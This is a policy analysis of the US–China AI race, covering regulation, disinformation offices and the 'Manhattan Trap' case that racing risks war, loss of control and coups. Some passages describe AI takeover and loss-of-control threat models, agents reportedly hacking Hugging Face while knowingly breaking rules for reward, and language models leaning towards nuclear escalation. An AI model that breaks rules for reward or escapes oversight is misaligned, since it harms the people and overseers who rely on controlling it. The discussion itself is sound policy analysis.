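Abiri also disputes the assumption that rules slow developers down enough to matter. He argues that well-designed rules can speed them up, because firms can plan around clear requirements. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision in a "sandbox" and cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The US Food and Drug Administration reduced its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and other reforms. He also notes that China regulates AI and that Baidu held back its Ernie chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it.

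These examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than none. The drug figures, for instance, compare one system of mandatory review with another. The Baidu case even counts against Abiri's argument, since six months is a long delay in a race where he measures leads in months. It does undermine the complaint that only American companies would be held back. Abiri concedes that poor rules can be costly, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year.

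The remaining assumption is that reaching the frontier first, with few safeguards, makes a country safer overall. Abiri tests it over three periods taken from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony.

Abiri expects disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, and he considers three remedies for disinformation. Provenance standards attach a tamper-evident record to a picture or video, showing where it came from and how it has been altered. Disclosure rules make platforms reveal how their algorithms choose what to spread. Liability makes platforms pay for foreseeable harm that they fail to prevent. Companies have voluntarily promised some of these measures, but Abiri finds that large-scale adoption has been sporadic or nonexistent, so he concludes that all three depend on regulation or treaties. A government that rejects such rules to develop AI faster leaves its citizens undefended against disinformation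 that adversaries can produce cheaply.

Abiri worries that over one to three years AI will help small groups make biological weapons, and that governments without safety tests or screening of DNA orders will notice too late. In the longer term, some supporters of racing say democracies must build AGI first to give it good values. Abiri replies that without strong safeguards, others will steal or copy the winner's system and strip out its protections. Others say safety researchers need frontier models to study. He answers that regulated developers can still study them, and that full access has not enabled researchers to fix the failures they already see. He also rejects the idea that early developers gain compounding advantages while safety discoveries help everyone, because early rules can attract talent and investment too. His main point is that nobody could recall a misaligned AGI after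 releasing it, so oversight has to come first.

When every country follows the reasoning of the Regulation Sacrifice, each drops its rules for fear that the others will, and all become more vulnerable. "Mutually Assured Deregulation", the paper named for this pattern, argues that it persists because companies like freedom from oversight, politicians like simple stories, and people tend to assume that a rival's gain must be their loss.

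There is good evidence that companies use the race this way. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the technology industry, says it observed in 2019 that talk of an arms race with China was used to oppose slower development and stronger regulation. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which never took effect. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would lose to China without it.

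But Abiri's remedies would not stop a foreign intelligence service from making disinformation, because it could run an open-weight model on its own computers and ignore American labelling rules. Rules for platforms would do more, since even a Russian operation needs an American audience, and platforms can limit what that audience sees. The AI race also does not explain all the gaps in American regulation. In 1996, long before concerns about Chinese AI, Congress gave websites broad immunity for what their users post, and the First Amendment would limit the government's power to punish false speech even without a race.

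### The American bodies that guarded against interference

The largest recent American retreat from countering interference was presented as a defense of free speech and had little to do with speed. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an order against federal censorship that accused Biden's administration of using the fight against misinformation to suppress Americans' speech.

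On 5 February Pam Bondi, the attorney general, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, saying this would free resources for more pressing work and end the risk of political abuse. That month the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect elections, put staff who had worked on disinformation on leave while it reviewed their work. On 16 April Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, closed his department's office for countering foreign information manipulation. He said it had cost more than $50 million a year and had spent millions silencing Americans. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that other parts of her agency would absorb the core functions of its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which she called redundant.

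These offices published warnings, and according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), those at CISA, the FBI and the State Department had also exchanged information with private companies about foreign-backed operations. An intelligence agency may know who runs a network of accounts when the platform does not, but only the platform can see everything the accounts post.

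The free-speech objection is serious. Officials who decide what counts as disinformation will be tempted to include their opponents' opinions, and a platform that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order. This worry predates Trump's second term. The Biden administration disbanded the Department of Homeland Security's Disinformation Governance Board in 2022, within months of creating it, after critics said the government should not dictate the truth. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the government's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether those contacts were lawful.

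The objection is strongest when officials judge the truth of what Americans say, and much weaker when they only reveal that someone posing as a Wisconsin voter is a Russian officer, because exposing him doesn't ban any opinion. A narrower office could have only exposed foreign impostors, though it would still have faced hard cases when foreign accounts repeated what real Americans believed.

Fu thinks the cuts, together with AI, have left the United States arguably more open to foreign interference than ever. But she does not want restoring the agencies to be the main solution, because they can violate the liberties of diaspora communities. She cites the Justice Department's China Initiative, which she says criminalised Chinese scientists. She wants the states to resist Washington's reluctance to regulate AI companies, and she supports investing in independent fact-checking like the kind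 Taiwan has developed against propaganda from Beijing.

Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told Axios that the private sector would have to help. But according to Defense One, Republicans and the Trump administration have also pressed social media companies to end moderation and forced universities to end their monitoring programmes. The companies and universities best placed to replace the government's work are therefore less able to do it.

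The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor. Defense One found no meaningful mention in it of AI's role in disinformation or election interference, which officials had discussed at length two years earlier. The omission does not show that the danger has receded. The government had spent the previous year dismantling the offices that looked for it, and European officials were still warning about it that week.

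## The case that racing is itself the threat

Some writers on AI policy think the race is itself the gravest danger, and that it would remain dangerous even if the United States led throughout. Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race to superintelligence: a country could lose, since at most one can win; it could provoke a war with its rival; or the winner could lose control of the system. They consider loss of control potentially the worst outcome because it could mean human extinction. Others add that the winning country could lose its democracy to the people who control the system.

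### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to people who want the United States to build superintelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They grant two of the proposal's assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They then examine what else those assumptions imply.

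A rival that believed advanced AI could defeat any army would see the American project as a threat to its existence and might attack to stop it. Such a system could also defeat its makers' army if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government. So the same belief that makes coming first look essential also implies that the attempt is extremely dangerous.

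A country benefits from winning only if it gets past all these dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that it had an 80% chance of avoiding war, then an 80% chance of keeping control of the system, then an 80% chance of keeping its democracy. Its chance of managing all three would be about 51%. If it also had only a 70% chance of finishing ahead of its rival, the figure would fall to about 36%. "We would probably win" is therefore a weak argument for entering the race, though to decide whether to race, a government would also have to compare these odds with its prospects if it held back and the rival did not.

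### Why a rival might attack

Nuclear deterrence works because even the losing side in a war could destroy some of the winner's cities. An American AI system that could disable China's nuclear weapons would end China's power to retaliate. If Chinese leaders learned that such a system was six months from completion, they would have to resist before it was ready or not at all.

Katzke and Futerman think China's leaders might try a limited attack on American data centres or chip plants, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or, at the extreme, small nuclear weapons. Beijing would be betting that Washington would not respond with full-scale nuclear war, because China could still strike back. That would be a terrible bet, but it might look better than waiting. This would be what scholars call a preventive war, one that a state starts to stop a rival before it grows too strong.

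American promises of good behaviour would only partly reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a promise made today would have to hold when the United States was far stronger and had much more to gain by breaking it. The officials who made it might also have left office or changed their minds. The fact that private companies are building the AI might not reassure Beijing either. Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

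According to Katzke and Futerman, a country could race without a serious risk of attack only under one of three conditions:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then, they argue, there is nobody to race against.
- It keeps the project secret. This is unlikely, because rivals can watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. The Manhattan Project itself leaked to the Soviet Union.
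- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning. But this requires a very close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

They dismiss the first condition too quickly. A government might expect a rival that is oblivious to the importance of advanced AI today to recognize it in two years, and hurry to finish before then. But hurrying might alert the rival.

Better security does not solve the problem either. If China can steal the American model, the lead disappears, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack. Concentrating the work in a few heavily guarded sites would also make an attack easier. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, though this is weak evidence because the players did not face the consequences of a real war.

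The obvious objection is that nuclear-armed states do not attack each other over data centres. Rendall and colleagues take it seriously. They say policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still only theoretical, and that it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, an American policy research institute, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would be likely to have good enough intelligence to justify a war. There is also no obvious point at which to strike.

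These objections seriously weaken the case for a limited attack. A limited attack would probably leave much of the other side's AI programme intact, and one large enough to end the programme would look like the start of a major war.

But governments have run such risks before. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Rendall and colleagues think a state might run them again to prevent a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Patell and Guest note that experts differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), is at the high end, and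 RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette are at the low end.

A deliberate Chinese strike on American data centres seems unlikely unless the evidence of a breakthrough is unusually clear. Chinese leaders might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to destroy them. They might also expect to catch up later. Any of these views makes waiting more attractive, and leaders usually hold some of them.

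War over Taiwan is easier to imagine. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Chinese leaders would only have to become somewhat more willing to take risks in a dispute they already care about, not decide to fight over AI itself. A blockade would now also cut off the chips that American laboratories need, which would give Chinese leaders more reason to impose one and American leaders more reason to break it.

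Even so, a blockade would be a poor way to stop an American project that was nearly finished, because existing data centres would keep running. It would do most harm to a project that still needed several more years of chip deliveries, but at that stage the danger would be least visible to Beijing.

### Nuclear crises with less time to think

A race could also lead to a nuclear war that neither side chose. The faster armies adopt AI, the faster their weapons become and the less time leaders have to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that leaders would have too little time to correct errors or calm a crisis by telephone. Swarms of autonomous drones might also do serious damage without crossing any recognised nuclear red line, and the victim might threaten force to stop them.

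As warning times shrink, governments may be tempted to let software make part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they won't, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep their word. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. The temptation would probably be strongest for a weaker state that was falling further behind, since it would fear losing its weapons before anyone could order their use.

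Software might react less rashly than a frightened president, but it could also miss things that people grasp intuitively. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, who thinks that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An adversary might also trick the software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. Those models are now more than two years old, so the experiments are better evidence that language models can have this problem than that current ones do.

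Even with people in charge, each side would be less sure of its own strength. A secret cyberattack might already have disabled part of one side's forces, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. And if a government believes that a rival's AI can find its submarines, it may put its missiles on hair-trigger alert and treat ambiguous signals as the start of an attack. The belief is dangerous even if it is false, because countermeasures may well protect nuclear forces, but a leader with ten minutes to decide might not trust them.

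It is less clear how much of this danger comes from racing to AGI. Drones and automated command systems need only narrow AI, and armies would keep buying them even if every laboratory stopped work on AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that general systems could speed up the development of narrow ones, and that a race raises tension and leaves less time for negotiation. This is plausible, but slowing frontier AI would still remove only part of the nuclear risk.

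Sarah Kreps, however, argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable. If the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead, there is a case for getting through it quickly. But this helps only if both sides can accept the outcome. Clear proof that one side is about to dominate would give the other more reason to attack.

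### Less time for safety at each level

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that doubling the speed of development halves the time for studying each generation of AI. This is true even for a country that cares about safety, and the shortfall builds up from one generation to the next.

Suppose that five generations separate today's models from superintelligence, and that each takes 12 months at an ordinary pace or six in a race. Suppose also that researchers need nine months to find each generation's main faults and learn to correct them. At the ordinary pace, they finish each time with three months to spare. In the race, they fall three months further behind with each generation and are 15 months behind after the fifth. Developers reach the same capability in both cases, but the race gives researchers 30 months to study the models instead of 60.

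Safety research may need frontier models, and a race gives researchers access to them sooner. But it also leaves less time to study each model before a stronger one appears, so the need for frontier models does not answer the argument that racing is itself a threat.

The reply is stronger if AI greatly speeds up safety research. In the example, AI assistants would have to cut the nine months to six for researchers to keep up. They might, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect fierce competition to push both people and AI systems into working on capabilities and fending off rivals. Some tests also can't be sped up, such as observing a model over several months of real use.

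The halving is an assumption, and it probably exaggerates the effect of rivalry with China, because American companies already compete hard with one another. If fear of China made them only 10% faster, a 12-month generation would shrink to about 11 months, and the researchers in the example would still finish in time. Researchers can also keep studying a model after its successor appears, although what they learn may come too late to help with the successor. The argument is much stronger against a crash programme that greatly speeds up development than against the ordinary claim that America should not fall behind.

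Belief in a decisive advantage makes the shortage of time more serious. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can gain such an advantage only if its AI improves extremely fast, because otherwise others will catch up. Methods of control are also most likely to fail during such fast improvement, because AI could pass through several levels of capability before anyone has tested whether the old methods still work. Control already appears imperfect. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Those agents could not have defeated an army, but developers had far more time to study them than they would have to study a system during an intelligence explosion.

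Technical success would not be enough either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Researchers who got AI to act as intended would prevent a takeover by AI with aims of its own. But a malicious group could still misuse a system that works as intended, a rival could still start a preventive war, and institutions could still break down under repeated disruptions. People could also hand over decisions to AI, one sensible step at a time, until they no longer governed themselves. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and public debate, and faster AI models would do little to speed up legislatures.

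### A takeover by the winners

Defenders of an American race usually want to protect democracy from an authoritarian China. Katzke and Futerman accept that aim but argue that winning could undermine it. A system that can overpower every foreign army can also overpower the American one, so the company, project leader or security officials who control it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country.

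Someone who attempts a coup today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to obey, and any of them can refuse. A superintelligent system could do much of their work and might never refuse. Developers could try to build in a refusal to obey unconstitutional orders, much as armies expect soldiers to disobey illegal ones. But somebody would have to decide what the system should refuse and check that the people closest to it haven't changed the rules. Katzke and Futerman think a race would leave too little time and openness for this. Congress can't supervise a project it knows little about, and a government that fears spies and foreign attack will want as few people as possible to know about it.

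Progress in controlling AI could make this danger worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if AI is unlikely to escape control, misuse may be more likely, because a system that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to operators who want to seize power.

The argument depends on a small group having a system that nobody else can match. The leading American companies are currently close in capability, which gives some protection, because a company that attempted a takeover would face resistance from people with comparable AI. A single national project of the kind the Review Commission recommended would weaken that protection. Keeping several companies in competition would preserve it but also keep up the pressure to hurry, so a government may have to accept more of one danger to reduce the other.

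Katzke and Futerman go further and suggest that superintelligence may be incompatible with democracy, because no institution could effectively limit that much power. If they are right, the objection applies to building superintelligence at all, even slowly. It is easier to accept the narrower claim that a country that builds such a system in haste and in secret is less likely to have put limits on the people who control it than one that takes its time.

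### If only some of the assumptions hold

The trap is strongest when leaders on both sides believe that superintelligence would be decisive. If neither does, China has little reason to attack and the United States has little reason to race for dominance, though both might still hurry for commercial reasons and neglect safety.

The difficult cases are those where the two sides disagree. Suppose American leaders believe superintelligence would be decisive, while Chinese leaders think it is a fantasy that Silicon Valley uses to attract investors. The United States would have a reason to race and would face little risk of attack, so the part of the trap that depends on war would not apply, at least until Chinese leaders changed their minds. If the beliefs were reversed, American companies that were pursuing profits and had no intention of racing for dominance could still frighten China into drastic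 action.

The other dangers depend on what AI can do, regardless of what governments believe. If AI improves gradually, developers have more time to keep control of it, but rivals also have more time to notice a growing lead and interfere with it. If AI turns out to be easy to control, the danger of losing control shrinks, but the danger of a coup remains and may grow. Weakening one assumption therefore seldom removes every reason against racing, though it can remove enough to change a government's decision.

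The most serious objection to this case is that a country that slows down may hand the lead to a less careful one. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds the technology. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad would go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%.

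The example leaves out war and a coup at home. If each had a 5% chance of spoiling an American success, the total risk of going ahead would rise from 10% to about 19%, almost the same as the risk of holding back. The decision would then depend on differences too small to estimate. It would also change if the government thought human extinction worse than Chinese dominance, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest it may be.

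They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a rival is less likely to race if it does not feel threatened. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect both countries to prefer restraint if each can trust the other to show it. So the case against racing supports joint restraint by the United States and China much more strongly than restraint by either one alone.

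Even a country acting alone has options short of stopping. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more familiar American policy of keeping a general technological lead over China, which they say doesn't require such a race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Their goal is for the country to avoid disaster however fast AGI arrives.

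## Whether China is racing, and whether "race" is the right word

The arguments for and against racing both rest on the assumption that two governments are trying to reach the same goal first. Many China specialists doubt that Beijing is in such a race. They think it mainly wants to use AI across its economy, and some add that American companies promoted the story of a race to AGI because it was useful to them. If these critics are right, the United States could safely be more cautious than either argument implies.

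### Electricity or the atomic bomb

Finishing an atomic bomb first mattered enormously because a half-built bomb is useless. Inventing first mattered less with electricity, because a generator did little for anyone until firms had redesigned their factories around it, and a country that was late to invent could still be early to redesign its factories. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in past industrial revolutions, the country that gained most was the one that spread new general-purpose technologies furthest, which was not always the one that invented them.

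An April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that AI has no single threshold that gives a country a permanent advantage, and that the economic gains go to whichever country spreads it through industry first. China looks strong by that measure, with 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. The article extends the point to armies, which need tested, certified models built into working systems. The American military can take over a year to certify a model, so a lead of a few months at the frontier might disappear before soldiers can use it.

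Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that if anyone can buy a good model cheaply, owning the best one matters less than using a good one well. Recent Chinese models came within a few percent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price.

On this view "race" is a misleading word because, as two legal scholars put it in Lawfare, a race implies a finish line and AI competition has none. But that depends on how AI develops. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, there would be a single critical point in one case, an intelligence explosion. If AI does design better AI, the history of electricity is a poor guide, because electric motors never designed better electric motors. A country that had concentrated on using AI in its industries might then fall behind permanently.

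Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University is probably the best-known critic of the race story, but even he calls it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He objects to the race story because he thinks China is not trying to get there first. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept that objection, since it is about China rather than the technology.

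### Who promoted the race story

Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay "The most dangerous fiction" states the charge against American companies most strongly. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he says the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". "When the chips are down", a longer April 2026 paper he wrote with three co-authors, traces the companies' part in promoting that story. The Transformer article on the race story draws on that paper and provides much of the evidence of lobbying.

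American AI companies and investors have invoked a race with China since at least 2017. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions in public money. He told them that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI had to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. In 2025, a group funded by Meta ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including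 one to relax copyright limits on training data.

Defence companies had contracts at stake. Shortly after the January 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. Wang's company, Scale AI, had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

People use the race to argue for opposing policies, as Amodei and Sacks do in their dispute over export controls. Nvidia sides with Sacks, arguing that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Politicians of both parties also invoke the race. Abiri cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said much the same. Altman, who was testifying, asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

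The story had another source besides companies that wanted fewer rules. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, traces it to people worried about AI safety. They had identified computing power as something governments could control, since advanced chips are physical objects that few companies make. In 2021 and 2022 they worried about misuse of AI in general, but their focus narrowed to China as officials looked for "choke points" in its technology industry. Several people from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, then joined the Biden administration and helped write the export controls.

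The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded that centre. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, and supports the organisation where the article's author is a resident journalist. Transformer's editor co-wrote "When the chips are down", so the article and the paper are not independent. To its credit, the article names its funder's grantees among those who shaped Biden's policy. But nearly all its examples of self-serving lobbying involve companies that opposed safety rules or sold to the Pentagon, and a differently funded outlet might have chosen others.

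The lobbying explains why Americans have heard so much about the race, but it does not show that the story is false. A company can profit from a true warning, and Rendall and colleagues think some of the people who repeat this one believe it. The lobbying is still a good reason to disregard the companies' word and ask for evidence.

In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the Review Commission's 2024 report mentioned AGI only a handful of times in 793 pages, always in passages that recommended racing to build it. Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but nothing in the report supported that claim. Lovely compares this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet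 Union actually had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. The comparison is fair as a warning, but American intelligence has also underestimated rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several years earlier than American intelligence had expected.

### China's plans and spending

The Chinese government does not mention AGI or superintelligence in its AI+ Initiative. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, it promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now, and that the initiative continues this approach.

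Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* for The Wire China in 2025. They say most of the Chinese government's influential advisers do not think AGI is imminent and see today's methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. China's leaders mainly want to move the economy away from cheap exports, and AI is one way to do so.

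Official documents are imperfect evidence, since a government that was secretly racing would be unlikely to announce it. But Beijing also uses national plans to direct spending by local officials and state-owned firms. If it left AGI out of those plans to hide a crash programme, it would lose much of the help those officials and firms could give.

A large secret programme would also need many chips in a few places. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, a step the publication considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence that China isn't racing, because the US government hasn't centralised American computing power either. American companies are building the technology, and Chinese companies could do the same.

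Chinese AI developers have far less to spend than American ones. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This leaves out large firms such as Alibaba, which can pay for AI from their other businesses, but the gap between the two countries in total private investment was even wider in 2024.

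Low spending could mean that Chinese companies don't want to race or that they can't. In a debate reported by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on scale.

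The H200 sales help separate these explanations. Beijing has avoided the chips to build up its own industry, which looks like the choice of a government that expects the contest to last many years. A government that was short of chips and desperate to reach AGI first would presumably buy every good chip its rival offered. Beijing may also fear that Washington would cut off the supply again, but a country rushing to reach AGI would probably have stocked up while it could.

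Chinese laboratories also publish their best work. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country shows the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. A state that saw its companies' models as steps towards a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let Americans download the trained parameters. Publishing makes much more sense for companies that want customers. According to The Cipher Brief, Alibaba gave away its Qwen models to attract business for its cloud service, and DeepSeek published its own to recruit researchers.

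But some of the evidence for the adoption view can be read another way. Zhu Songchun runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Both believe that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. Someone who agrees with them would see robots in factories as a route to AGI as well as a way to raise productivity. American observers who look only for giant data centres could miss a Chinese attempt at AGI that took this form.

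### The evidence that China wants more

The heads of several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI, and Transformer names DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. They list Alibaba and Meta among the established companies now explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

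Chinese companies' ambition to build AGI matters more than critics of the race story sometimes admit. In the United States, companies are driving the work towards AGI, and the government mostly helps or stays out of the way. Chinese companies could also reach AGI without a government order, and the state could then take control of it. The companies' leaders may be partly putting on a show, since talk of AGI attracts investors and staff in Hangzhou as it does in San Francisco, but Chinese laboratories have produced models good enough that nobody can dismiss the aim as fantasy.

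China's leaders have been clear about wanting to compete. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called on the country to achieve self-reliance and "secure a competitive edge in AI" (Wong, 2025, *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*). He did not name the United States, and an edge in AI is not the same as AGI. But his remarks and the 2017 plan's aim of a first-mover advantage make it hard to believe that Beijing is indifferent to who leads.

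State support for chips is the clearest sign of urgency. Huawei's Ascend 910C powers large computing systems that China can build without Nvidia, and UTS (2025), an Australian university, describes the chip as comparable to top American ones. A later article from UTS (2025) predicts a harder push for a Chinese supply chain, from software to chips. Here Beijing's pace plainly depends on what Washington does, so the strict meaning of "race" fits better than it does for AGI. But the same chips can run hospital software or train a frontier model, so the effort to make them does not show which use the government cares about more.

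Military use is harder to judge. Triolo writes that all the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. That may be true, but it is limited reassurance, because the State Council's 2017 plan called for moving AI quickly into national defence, and an army can run DeepSeek's published models without a contract with the company. Still, every large military now adopts good commercial software, and doing so is no sign that a military is aiming at AGI.

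The physicist Steve Hsu, who has long rated China's technological abilities highly, came back from meetings in Beijing and Shanghai in 2024 with a report that both sides of this dispute can use. In a comment that Lovely reprinted, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, took Hsu's report to mean that China had no interest in an AI arms race, because people there were confident that they could copy any breakthrough within a few years and make more money from it. But Hsu himself, quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, said that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, and that the government had national plans to build data centres and produce the necessary chips.

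The two accounts are compatible if China aims to be a close follower, letting others pay for discoveries and then copying them quickly. China would not be racing to be first, but the United States would still have a rival close behind. The strategy is also cheap, which may explain why Chinese spending looks so low relative to China's results.

More recent evidence has not settled the matter. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", adding that they were describing how it talks and behaves in public. The evidence suggests that China wants to lead in AI and have its own chips, and that some of its companies have AGI ambitions, but it does not show a state programme to reach AGI before the United States.

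### Whether the United States acts as if it were racing

American conduct does not fit the idea of a race well either. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes between two kinds of contest. A government preparing for a war fought with AI would guard its best technology, even from third countries that might leak it, while one seeking economic supremacy would act more as if it were securing oil supplies and would want foreign customers. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China, which is hard to explain if officials believe that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing.

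The H200 is at least a generation behind Nvidia's best chip, as a reader of *China won't win the AI race* pointed out on the forum LessWrong, but it can still help a rival that is short of chips. The pursuit of market share therefore explains the sales better than the chip's age does. According to Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy journal, that pursuit is replacing the earlier policy of denying China chips.

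Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is real, but that American companies are racing one another, with China as the justification. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees and sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

If China stopped all frontier work tomorrow, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with one another and would probably slow down very little. But they would lose their best argument against regulation, and the government would lose its main reason for export controls. So rivalry with China seems to influence American policy more than the speed of American laboratories.

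The word "race" can mislead even when people are plainly hurrying. A writer for AI Impacts, a research group, imagines chess champions playing fiercely in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers. In the same way, companies or governments may go as fast as they can when speed does not serve even their own interests.

### Hidden intentions and self-fulfilling prophecies

Supporters of a race answer this evidence about China's aims by arguing that a prudent country should judge a rival by what it could do. Governments hide their intentions and can change them quickly, whereas factories, power stations and trained engineers take years to build. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China had a clear path to competing seriously once the Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing more often claim that China would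 race whatever the United States did, so American restraint would gain nothing.

The reply is a good reason to prepare for China changing its mind, but a weaker reason to speed up now. If no evidence about intentions can count against the existence of a race, the United States ought to be racing every country with capable engineers, including its allies. The evidence about capabilities is also mixed, since China has plenty of electricity and engineers but not enough advanced chips. A sudden national effort would require construction and power use that satellite images and utility data would probably reveal, which might give Washington a year or more of warning. Whether that would be enough depends on how fast AI improves near the threshold, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion within months will not want to rely on it.

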